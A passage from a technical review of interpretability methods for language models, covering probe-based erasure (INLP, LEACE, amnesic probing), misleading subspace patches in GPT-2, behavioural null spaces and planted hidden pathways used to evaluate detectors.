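| Small, S₃ | 3 | 96 of 128 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Small, Dyck-2 | 0 | 32 of 128 | – | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Small, Dyck-2 | 0 | 100 of 128 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 9–11 | 140 of 768 | 0.54 (0.50) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck-2 | 6–10 | 256 of 768 | 0.42 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

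When only the probe's direction was removed, Pythia never lost more than 3.6% on Parity in relative terms, so the variable looked unimportant. INLP reverses that conclusion, with a loss of 71%. The pretrained Mamba-130M lost 0.02% on Parity when only the probe's direction was removed and 89% with INLP, compared with about 1% when a random subspace was removed. With INLP, the small non-transformers lost between 78% and 98% on Parity and S₃, except for Mamba on Parity, which lost 46% on average.

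For the small models, the paper gives inconsistent figures for the harm done by the single-direction edits. Its main text puts the losses on Parity and S₃ at no more than 4.9%, but its description of the control experiments gives 32% for the transformer on Parity. The reversal is therefore clearest in the pretrained models, although even their results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity.

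Pythia's 3.6% loss occurred in its last layer, where only the final normalisation could have compensated. Information surviving within that layer is a better explanation than compensation, especially since INLP had to remove 140 directions on average before a new probe performed close to chance.

The last layer is a less useful place to show that a model depends on a variable. On Parity and S₃, the small transformer's probe also read its last layer, which feeds only a normalisation step and the output layer. An ordinary output layer is itself a linear classifier, so it will probably fail if no linear probe can read the answer there. Dyck-2 is a better test because three more layers follow the edit. Removing 32 directions there reduced the small transformer's performance by 83%, compared with 4% for a random subspace.

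The random subspaces are a lenient control, like Jalal-Kamali's random direction, because removing 140 random dimensions out of 768 eliminates only 18% of a vector's squared length on average. The comparison rules out the number of dimensions as the cause of the damage, but the selected directions may also have carried other information the model needed.

### Checking the edit itself

A probe's direction can also account for little of the variation in the activations. Researchers often rescale all coordinates to the same spread before training a probe, then divide each of its weights by that coordinate's original standard deviation to get a direction in the original space. This gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary.

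Suppose h = (y, 0.1y). Rescaling makes the two coordinates identical, and the probe weights them equally. In the original space, the probe's direction is proportional to (1, 10), and projecting out this direction turns (y, 0.1y) into about (0.98y, −0.10y). The old probe now outputs 0, but the edit has removed almost nothing.

Jiang screens for this by measuring projection energy, the variance of the activations along a direction. In the example, the probe's direction has about 8% of the energy of an average random direction. Jiang interprets a single-direction result only if the ratio of the direction's energy to that random average is at least 3. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the ratio averaged 1.0, so the 0.02% loss isn't evidence about whether the model needs the variable. High energy alone didn't explain the harmful edits, because edits along random directions with nearly the same variance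 as the probe's caused losses of at most 0.4%.

The probe and the edit must also use the same tensor (array of activations). In Pythia, the standard software returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation, but an edit to the last block's output is applied before it. A Mamba block returns two parts that add up to the residual stream. Using only one gives a vector that differs from the real stream by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end. Jiang reads and edits the stream immediately after each block in every model. In an earlier analysis with mismatched tensors, no layer of Mamba-130M had appeared sensitive to removing a single direction. After the mismatch was corrected, removing one direction reduced performance on Dyck-2 by 46%.

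Even with both checks in place, a probe can be most accurate at one layer while removing its direction does the most damage at another. In Pythia-160M on Dyck-2, these were layers 11 and 7, respectively.

### Amnesic probing and its collateral damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing a variable with INLP and observing the model's behaviour. They erased grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this property raised word-prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. This is good evidence that BERT does not use the property at this point in the network, because the edit removed the linearly readable copies and no later block could restore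 them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the property in earlier layers.

Large effects were harder to interpret. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with INLP and with newer methods, including LEACE, which removes far fewer directions than INLP. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% with nothing removed. Each random column shows the accuracy after removing as many random directions as the method to its left.

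| Property erased | INLP | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Both methods reduced the accuracy of new probes to roughly that of always guessing the most common class. But for two of the three properties, removing random directions did even more damage than INLP. Most of INLP's effect on grammatical relations therefore came from the size of the edit. INLP used 779 projections on vectors with 768 coordinates. LEACE used 41, and accuracy fell by about 7 points instead of 85, though still by much more than in the random control.

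### When one edit is enough

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear recovery of class labels is impossible if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equivalently, no coordinate covaries with the labels. "Impossible" here means that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including the one usually used to train probes.

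LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. For a variable with two values, let δ be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

h' = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] ÷ [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction estimates how far h lies towards one class or the other, and LEACE subtracts that much of δ. For h = (y, y), δ is (1, 1). Σ isn't invertible here, but the general version of the formula still works. If y is 0 and 1 equally often, LEACE moves every activation to (½, ½), which erases both copies in one step.

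Removing the right direction is therefore always enough for a variable with two values. INLP removed an average of 96 directions for Parity in the small transformer, so its number of rounds isn't a count of copies of the information. The difference comes from how each method chooses directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) shows that the direction a classifier finds can be a poor choice for removal, and that an effective projection has to take all the points into account. Applying LEACE to Jiang's Parity models would test the same claim with a much smaller edit.

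The choice of erasure method can also change where a variable seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, where it removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. LEACE had a small effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

### What erasure leaves behind

Erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear probe can read. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A transformer's MLP blocks are also nonlinear, so they can use information that a linear probe misses. For example, if a coordinate h is 0 for one class and equally often −1 or +1 for the other, both classes average 0, which satisfies LEACE's condition. But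 two neurons, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), add up to |h|, which separates the classes perfectly.

Jiang compared linear and nonlinear probes on activations from the intact models and found almost no difference. The linear probes were already close to perfect there, so the comparison couldn't show what would survive an erasure. Information may have survived erasure in one of the Mamba models on Parity. After INLP, a new probe scored 0.514, with chance at 0.5, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The edit was in the last layer, and the final normalisation, which isn't linear, may have made the answer readable again.

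*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking examples when the class averages are equal. Suppose one class always has the value 0, while the other has +1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly. A variable can also remain readable within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of gender, which may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. A refitted probe should therefore use the same kind of inputs as the task.

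Erasure can also remove too much. LEACE shifts every feature whose average differs between the classes, even if it isn't part of the variable being erased. Similarly, in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) made conditions as favourable as possible for a probing classifier to learn only the intended concept, and it still gave weight to other features.

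Elazar and colleagues try to detect such damage by giving the erased labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the labels are enough to make up for the loss. But they acknowledge that a retrained model might also use the labels to make up for other missing information. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy after LEACE with the labels restored was almost 97%, higher than in the original model, so the labels did more than replace what the edit had removed.

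### Telling a copy from recomputation

Later layers can also restore an erased variable. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that BERT passes a noun's grammatical number (singular or plural) to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. If someone erased number at the verb's position before this transfer, later layers could restore it from those words.

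To tell whether later layers recompute erased information or the edited layer kept a copy, researchers can train new probes at the edited layer and every later one. Elazar and colleagues did this for the later layers in BERT. For visible words, the new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate after they erased broad parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate after erasure in the upper layers. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, later probes were 33–42% accurate after erasure at layer 2, not far above the 32% from always guessing the most common class. Later layers may use a visible word's identity to work out its part of speech again, but the experiment doesn't test this.

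The table assumes that the probe was accurate before the edit and that the edit moved the activations by a meaningful amount.

| New probe at the edited layer | New probes at later layers | Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | Unchanged | A copy survived in the edited layer |
| Accurate | Accurate | Worse | The model depends on the removed direction, although a copy survived |
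| At chance | Accurate | Unchanged | Later layers made the variable readable again |
| At chance | At chance | Unchanged | The model didn't need the linearly readable variable from this layer onwards |
| At chance | At chance | Worse | The model needed the variable, or something the edit removed with it |

A surviving copy doesn't rule out compensation, because later components may still respond to the loss of the direction. Freezing them at their clean values, as in earlier experiments, would show whether the output depends on their response.

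If the variable is unreadable at the edited layer but readable again later, it may have come from another position or from a nonlinear trace at the same position. Erasing the variable at every position tests whether it came from another one. Elazar and colleagues left BERT's special tokens unedited, so those tokens could have carried some of the information forward. A nonlinear probe at the edited layer tests for a nonlinear trace, but if one kind of nonlinear probe fails, another might still succeed.

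A variable can also return without self-repair. In Lasri and colleagues' example, the intact BERT model already passes grammatical number to the verb, so number can reappear there without any component changing what it does. Only a comparison with the clean run can show compensation, as with a projection that rises again after a single removal.

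## Patches that work through a normally silent direction

Ablating a direction can leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the information stored there. Patching can produce the opposite error, making a direction the model does not normally use appear to control the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this happens in GPT-2 models. The misleading direction is a mixture of two others, neither of which has any effect when patched alone.

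The first direction is causally disconnected, which means that it varies with some feature of the input, but setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. The second is dormant, which means that it hardly varies between natural inputs, so copying its value from one input to another does nothing, but a value outside the natural range would change the output. Unlike a dormant backup, a dormant direction needn't take over from anything.

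### Adding two silent directions

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output y equals the second. We want to patch from a source activation, (1, 0), into a target activation, (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the two inputs but is disconnected from y, and the second is dormant because it is 0 for both inputs.

Patching along a unit vector v replaces the target's projection with the source's:

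h' = h_target + (h_source·v − h_target·v)v.

For v = (1, 1)/√2 the two projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2. They differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to the target and gives (0, 1).

| Part copied from the source | Target activation afterwards | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
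| Projection onto (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Projection onto (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

On both natural inputs, the projections onto (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are equal, and their effects on y cancel. Copying only one projection makes the two unequal, which creates an activation that neither input produces. Grant and colleagues study how to tell when such unnatural activations activate hidden pathways.

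Removing a direction can cause the same problem. Projecting v out of (−1, 0) gives (−½, ½), so y changes from 0 to ½ although neither coordinate mattered before. Removing the whole plane gives (0, 0) and leaves y at 0.

The patch direction v need not weight the disconnected and dormant directions equally. If v lies at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the patch changes the dormant coordinate by cos α × sin α times the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction. Makelov and colleagues prove that this factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it is ½. At 10 degrees it is still 0.17. A nearly null direction can therefore look causal if the inputs differ a lot along it and the output is sensitive to its small non-null component.

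### Name order in GPT-2 small

In the circuit for indirect object identification, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The name movers use it to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for a single direction that carries this signal at the last token, first in the 3,072 neuron outputs of layer 8's MLP and then in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP in the task.

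They found each direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as intended. Here the patch was supposed to make the model answer as if the names were in the source sentence's order. They trained on several hundred pairs of sentences and tested on a new template with new names, objects and places. The two sentences in each test pair contained the same two names in opposite orders, so a successful patch would lower the margin of the right name over the repeated one. A fall of 100% brings the margin to zero, and a larger fall makes the model prefer the repeated name.

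| What they patched | Fall in the margin | Sentences where the wrong name overtook the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
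| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the learned MLP direction cut the margin almost in half, while copying the entire MLP activation, which contains that direction, slightly increased it. To explain this, Makelov and colleagues used the MLP's output weights to split the direction into two parts. The output matrix turns 3,072 neuron outputs into the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, so its null space, where changes can't affect the output, has at least 2,304 dimensions. One part of the direction lies in this null space, and the other lies in the matrix's row space, which consists of all vectors perpendicular to the null space.

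Patching along the row-space part alone lowered the margin by only 13.5%. Most of the effect therefore required the null-space part, which can't influence the output by itself. The null-space part differed strongly between the two name orders, and the row-space part converted this difference into a change in the output, as in the two-coordinate example. The row-space part was only approximately dormant, since patching it alone still had some effect.

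Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP wrote along the residual-stream direction that most affects the name movers' attention. Without the patch, this contribution barely depended on the order of the names. The patch made this dependence strong and reversed it. They found the same problem when they patched 100-dimensional subspaces of the MLP.

The learned direction in the residual stream passed the same test. No residual-stream direction lies in the null space of every later head's query matrix (the weights that help determine where a head attends), so Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' query matrices read. Removing the part of the direction outside those dimensions reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They also found that the four heads known to produce the signal were the only components whose output along this direction depended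 on the name order.

They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because all communication between layers at a token position has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that share little information with each other, so that changing one is less likely to create an unnatural combination. The misleading direction in the two-coordinate example would fail that criterion, because the projection onto it always equals the projection onto the perpendicular direction.

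### Swapping facts in GPT-2 XL

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts and tried to make the model complete the prompt for one fact with the answer to the other, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the answer for the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in one MLP layer and patched it at the last token of the subject's name.

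These patches often switched the answer, but copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, as did patching along the row-space part of the learned direction. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the null-space part and 0.4 with the row-space part.

This may explain why ROME can edit a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it, as earlier work found. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, an intervention along one direction closely approximates a ROME edit, and that the intervention stops working without its null-space part. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

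### Why such directions may be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. For example, an early head might write a feature along direction r, and a later head might read it.

- The MLP's output matrix typically has full rank, so some combination of neuron outputs would write r into the stream. If the MLP doesn't normally write this feature, that combination is dormant.
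- The MLP reads the same stream, so its neurons respond differently depending on the feature. With four times as many neurons as stream coordinates, a linear probe can usually still recover the feature from their outputs, and even from the part in the null space. This supplies the disconnected direction.

Neither ingredient depends on what the MLP has learned. To check this, Makelov and colleagues replaced layer 8's MLP weights with random ones in a side computation. They trained a direction on the random neurons' activations and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the margin more than patching along the direction they had found in the real MLP. The random weights can't have contained a mechanism for the task, so a successful patch in this position isn't evidence that the MLP contains one.

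### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the patches reveal a fact about distributed representations, in which a feature is spread over many neurons. When an input changes, a layer's activation moves in a direction determined by the earlier weights, and this movement need not avoid the null space of the next matrix. A good representation will therefore usually have a component in that null space.

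The null space covers three quarters of the MLP's dimensions, so it contains on average three quarters of the squared length of a single neuron's axis. The learned direction's null-space part had a length of about 0.65, which accounts for only about 42% of the direction's squared length. By this measure, patching an ordinary neuron would look more suspicious than patching the learned direction.

Wu and colleagues go further and argue that the row-space test can reject correct explanations. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, with hidden activation (x, 0, x) and output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, and the row-space part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this part preserves only 20% of the effect, so if the target has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, the output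 becomes 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation uses a vector of length 0.45 in a formula meant for unit vectors. After rescaling to length 1, the same patch produces (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third coordinate passes the test. Wu and colleagues say that the original code rescales the vector, but that this would make the problem worse, which is incorrect in this example. If a direction points exactly along the difference between two activations, its rescaled row-space part gives the same layer output as the full direction. A direction therefore doesn't fail the test just because natural activations also vary in the null space.

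The test also fails to separate the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the correct one in the toy network. Both pass because the network's row space is a single line, so every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part after rescaling. The test is more informative for a real MLP, whose row space has hundreds of dimensions, but passing it doesn't prove that the model uses a direction.

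Wu and colleagues make another argument, which is harder to dismiss, by describing the same toy network in different coordinates, along (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). These directions contribute x, −x and x to the output. The supposedly misleading direction now looks like a genuine copy of the signal that a second direction cancels, and no experiment on the output can show which description is right.

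Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network and acknowledge that the MLP in GPT-2 could also contain two subspaces that cancel. They consider this unlikely because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair, and the experiment with random weights supports them. Their argument also depends on treating heads and MLPs as meaningful units, because the learned direction could look natural in a description that combines the MLP's activations with those of other components.

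The same ambiguity affects the distinction between null and compensated directions. We can always write a null direction as the sum of two directions with opposite effects, as in the two-coordinate example. These effects cancel within a single matrix multiplication, without any later component responding. We should therefore call a direction compensated only if we can identify a component whose output changes when the direction is removed.

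### Disputes about the measurements

Wu and colleagues also criticise how Makelov and colleagues measured success. The MLP patch made the wrong name more likely than the right one in only 4.2% of sentences, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage fall in the margin can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin would fall by about 50%, but the model's behaviour would barely change.

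However, the average margin of about 3.3 corresponds to odds of 27 to 1 for the right name, so a fall of 46.7% still leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several heads together write the signal. Wu and colleagues' own results support this argument. When they trained directions on individual heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including the two that earlier work had identified as sources of the signal. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show that a patch had no important effect.

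They also object to conclusions based on how much activations vary along each part of the direction, since a strongly correlated activation may have little causal effect. That is true, but the main result doesn't depend on these correlations. The weights are enough to prove that the null-space part is disconnected, and the comparison with the row-space part is itself an intervention.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. According to Wu and colleagues, such a direction may only return the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment shows that training can find a successful patch where copying the whole layer does nothing, but not that this would still happen with training on many facts and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues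 did for name order.

Both groups locate the name-order signal in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues reproduced the flip rates of about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They also traced the signal to layer 8's attention block, since directions learned from the stream had a flip rate of about 11% before the layer and 69% after it. The groups disagree mainly about whether to call the MLP direction an illusion or a latent structure.

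### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general reason to distrust a direction that has more effect than the activation containing it. They prove that, for changes small enough for a linear approximation, splitting an activation into perpendicular parts and patching each separately gives effects that sum to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

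For the MLP in GPT-2 small, the learned direction accounts for 46.7% and the whole activation for −8%, so the rest of the activation accounts for about −55%. In the two-coordinate example, the corresponding numbers are 1, 0 and −1. The result holds whether or not any direction is dormant, so if patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, that doesn't by itself show that the patch opened a hidden pathway.

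Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the excess to training methods that reward a larger effect. Across fourteen models, patching directions trained with the usual DAS objective had far more effect than patching the whole activation just before the output. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). The model may well use that direction, but the size of the patch's effect probably overstates how much.

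A patch can also mislead without an exact null space. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes patches that combine two causally unrelated directions, one of which may encode a real feature that the model doesn't use for the task. Splitting the direction by the weights would miss such a case, because later components read both parts.

The null-space part in layer 8's MLP shows that a direction can be easy to decode and still unused. A probe trained on those neurons doesn't use the output weights, so its direction will probably mix null-space and row-space parts. Removing that direction could make the MLP write a signal it doesn't normally write, and the change in the output would look like evidence that the model had been using the direction. Repeating the ablation with only the row-space part, rescaled to unit length, would help reveal the mistake.

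## Telling harmless changes from hidden pathways

The misleading patches in GPT-2 worked by creating activations that no natural input produces. Most interventions do this to some extent, so an unnatural activation isn't enough reason to reject a result. In the November 2025 paper that defined the behavioural null space, Grant and colleagues examined when such activations undermine a conclusion and when they are harmless.

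### How interventions produce unnatural activations

Grant and colleagues altered activations in Llama-based language models in three common ways. They added the difference between two average activations, replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patched along directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS). They also had the natural activation that each altered one should have matched. The altered and natural sets differed on several measures, including the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other.

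Copying a coordinate from one natural activation into another can produce an activation outside the natural range. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) both lie inside it, but copying the first coordinate of (0.8, 0) into (0, 0.8) gives (0.8, 0.8), which is outside the disc, 1.13 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes contain every combination that such patches can create.

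Steering, which adds a vector to the activations at every token, also moves them outside the natural set. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely does this, and extends the result to vectors computed as a difference of averages. The proofs only address whether activations are exactly in the set, so they don't show how far the activations move or whether the difference matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives evidence that leaving the set can matter. On questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", moving activations along a curve fitted to natural ones produced outputs similar to the model's ordinary outputs, while moving them in a straight line produced outputs far from those.

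A patch can give a component a natural value and still produce an unnatural combination of activations, because the rest of the model is processing a different prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies this for whole attention heads and defines a head's interaction with the rest of the model as its effect under noising minus its effect under denoising. In the three-coordinate toy network, noising *a* has no effect and denoising it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1.

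They prove that the interaction is no larger than the product of three numbers: how much the head's output differs between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses the head differs, and the maximum curvature of the function from the residual stream to the output. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are similar. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). When indirect-object sentences were compared with sentences about three unrelated people, the correlation was only 0.51.

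Noising gives the backup name movers low scores because of negative interaction. Denoising makes other errors. It gives scores near zero to the heads that detect a repeated name, because those heads matter only when other heads are also active.

### Harmless to one claim and not to another

A change in the behavioural null space leaves the output of the chosen function ψ unchanged, even if the resulting activation never occurs naturally. In an example from Grant and colleagues, later layers read only the sign of a variable q. Suppose q is 1 on inputs where a related variable p is small, and 3 on inputs where p is large. Copying q = 1 into an input with a large p creates a combination the model never produces, but the output doesn't change because q is still positive. The patch is therefore harmless to the claim that later layers read the sign of q along this direction.

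The same patch would be poor evidence for a claim about the computation inside ψ, just as the unchanged output after removing a from the toy network doesn't show that a is unused. Grant and colleagues argue that a complete list of harmless changes would require a list of the claims those changes are meant to support. Researchers may even move activations outside their natural distribution on purpose, to check that a direction is null.

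### A patch that activates a silent unit

Their main example of a harmful change is a small network with three ReLU units, which read an activation h with four coordinates:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The score is the sum of the three units, and the network assigns an input to class A if the score is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn class B into class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

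| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds on both B inputs. On B2 it works through unit 1, which A1 also activates. On B1 it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations, so unit 3 is a hidden pathway. An experimenter who recorded only the final class would not see this difference.

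Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. For B1 this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose score is 0, and they conclude that the original success depended on the unnatural part of the activation. But B2 moves to the same point and also fails, although its original success involved no silent unit. The point is the average of A1 and A2, which the network doesn't assign to class A. Failure after this move therefore doesn't prove that a patch used a hidden pathway.

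Grant and colleagues also describe a case in which two coordinates normally cancel, as in the two-coordinate example. Let y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ vary between inputs but are always equal, so h₃ and h₄ normally determine y. Patching h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes y from 1 to −1. This matches the output for the source input, but only because the patch breaks the cancellation between h₁ and h₂. They think such exact pairs are unlikely in practical models, though they could arise when a layer's inputs vary along only a few directions.

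### When a null change matters in another context

An intervention can also leave the answer unchanged in one context and alter it in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They illustrate it by giving the three-unit network a further layer with three outputs, where c is a number that depends on the context:

- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + c − 1.

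The largest output determines the class, and ties go to the earlier letter. For B1 after the patch, A and B are both 0.25 and C is c − 0.5. The network outputs A as long as c is below 0.75, and C above that. On natural activations unit 3 is 0, so C is c − 1 and can't be the largest output until c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, only the patched activation gives C. Tests run only at c = 0.5 would not reveal the problem.

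Ablating a direction could likewise leave every tested answer unchanged while moving a later unit close to its threshold, so that a different prompt pushes it over. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations outside the null space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

### Testing the unnatural part of a change

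For claims to which only null-space changes are harmless, they propose a procedure that they call Algorithm 1:

1. Take an altered activation that should represent class K, and find its nearest neighbours among natural class-K activations.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these neighbours vary most, and project the altered activation onto the flat surface through their average that those directions span.
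3. Subtract the projection from the altered activation. The remainder, v, is its unnatural part.
4. Add v to many natural activations and record how much each addition changes the output of ψ.
5. Call v harmless if the largest change stays below a chosen tolerance.

In the three-unit network, the class-A activations lie on a line, and the unnatural part of the patched B1 is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to A2 raises the score from 0.5 to 1, so the procedure rejects it at any tolerance below 0.5. The unnatural part of the patched B2 is (0, 0, 0, 0.5), which changes the score by at most 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.1, the procedure would reject this patch too, although it activates no silent unit. The procedure tests whether v is behaviourally null on the chosen activations, and a change can fail that test by acting through units the network normally uses. The procedure can also miss a dormant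 change if the chosen activations don't include the right context.

### Training patches to stay near natural activations

Another approach is to train the intervention so that it produces fewer unnatural activations. To the usual DAS objective, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual-latent loss, which compares each patched activation ĥ with a target t, the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patch should produce:

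loss = ½|ĥ − t|² − ½ × cosine similarity of ĥ and t.

In a Llama-based model, a small weight on this loss reduced the divergence without reducing the patches' success rate. In a small synthetic network with ten classes, the loss was applied only to the directions that carried the relevant variables. Using it in place of the usual DAS objective cut the divergence along the features from 0.032 to 0.007, while success on held-out classes stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also transferred better to a separate set of classes. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence correlated with poorer transfer (R² = 0.73), though the runs used different losses, which may account for part of the relationship.

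The loss reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The loss also requires natural examples with the right variable values. Averaging their activations can also cause problems, as in the three-unit network, where the average of the two class-A activations has a score of 0.

### Planting pathways in four models

In a real model, nobody knows which patches succeed through a hidden pathway, so it's hard to evaluate a detector. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two tasks were subject–verb agreement, where a model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and gender, where it continues phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

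Each planted unit reads the input of a later MLP at the final token, x, along a direction u:

unit = ReLU(u·x − threshold).

Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is always 0 unless someone intervenes. If the largest natural value is 5 and the threshold is 5.3, an intervention that raises u·x to 6 activates the unit at 0.7. They planted 24 units at a time, half reading directions along which natural activations vary a lot and half reading directions along which natural activations hardly vary.

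The planted units affect the model in four ways:

- Silent pathways write directly to the residual stream.
- Hijack pathways add input to one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread this input over 64 existing neurons.
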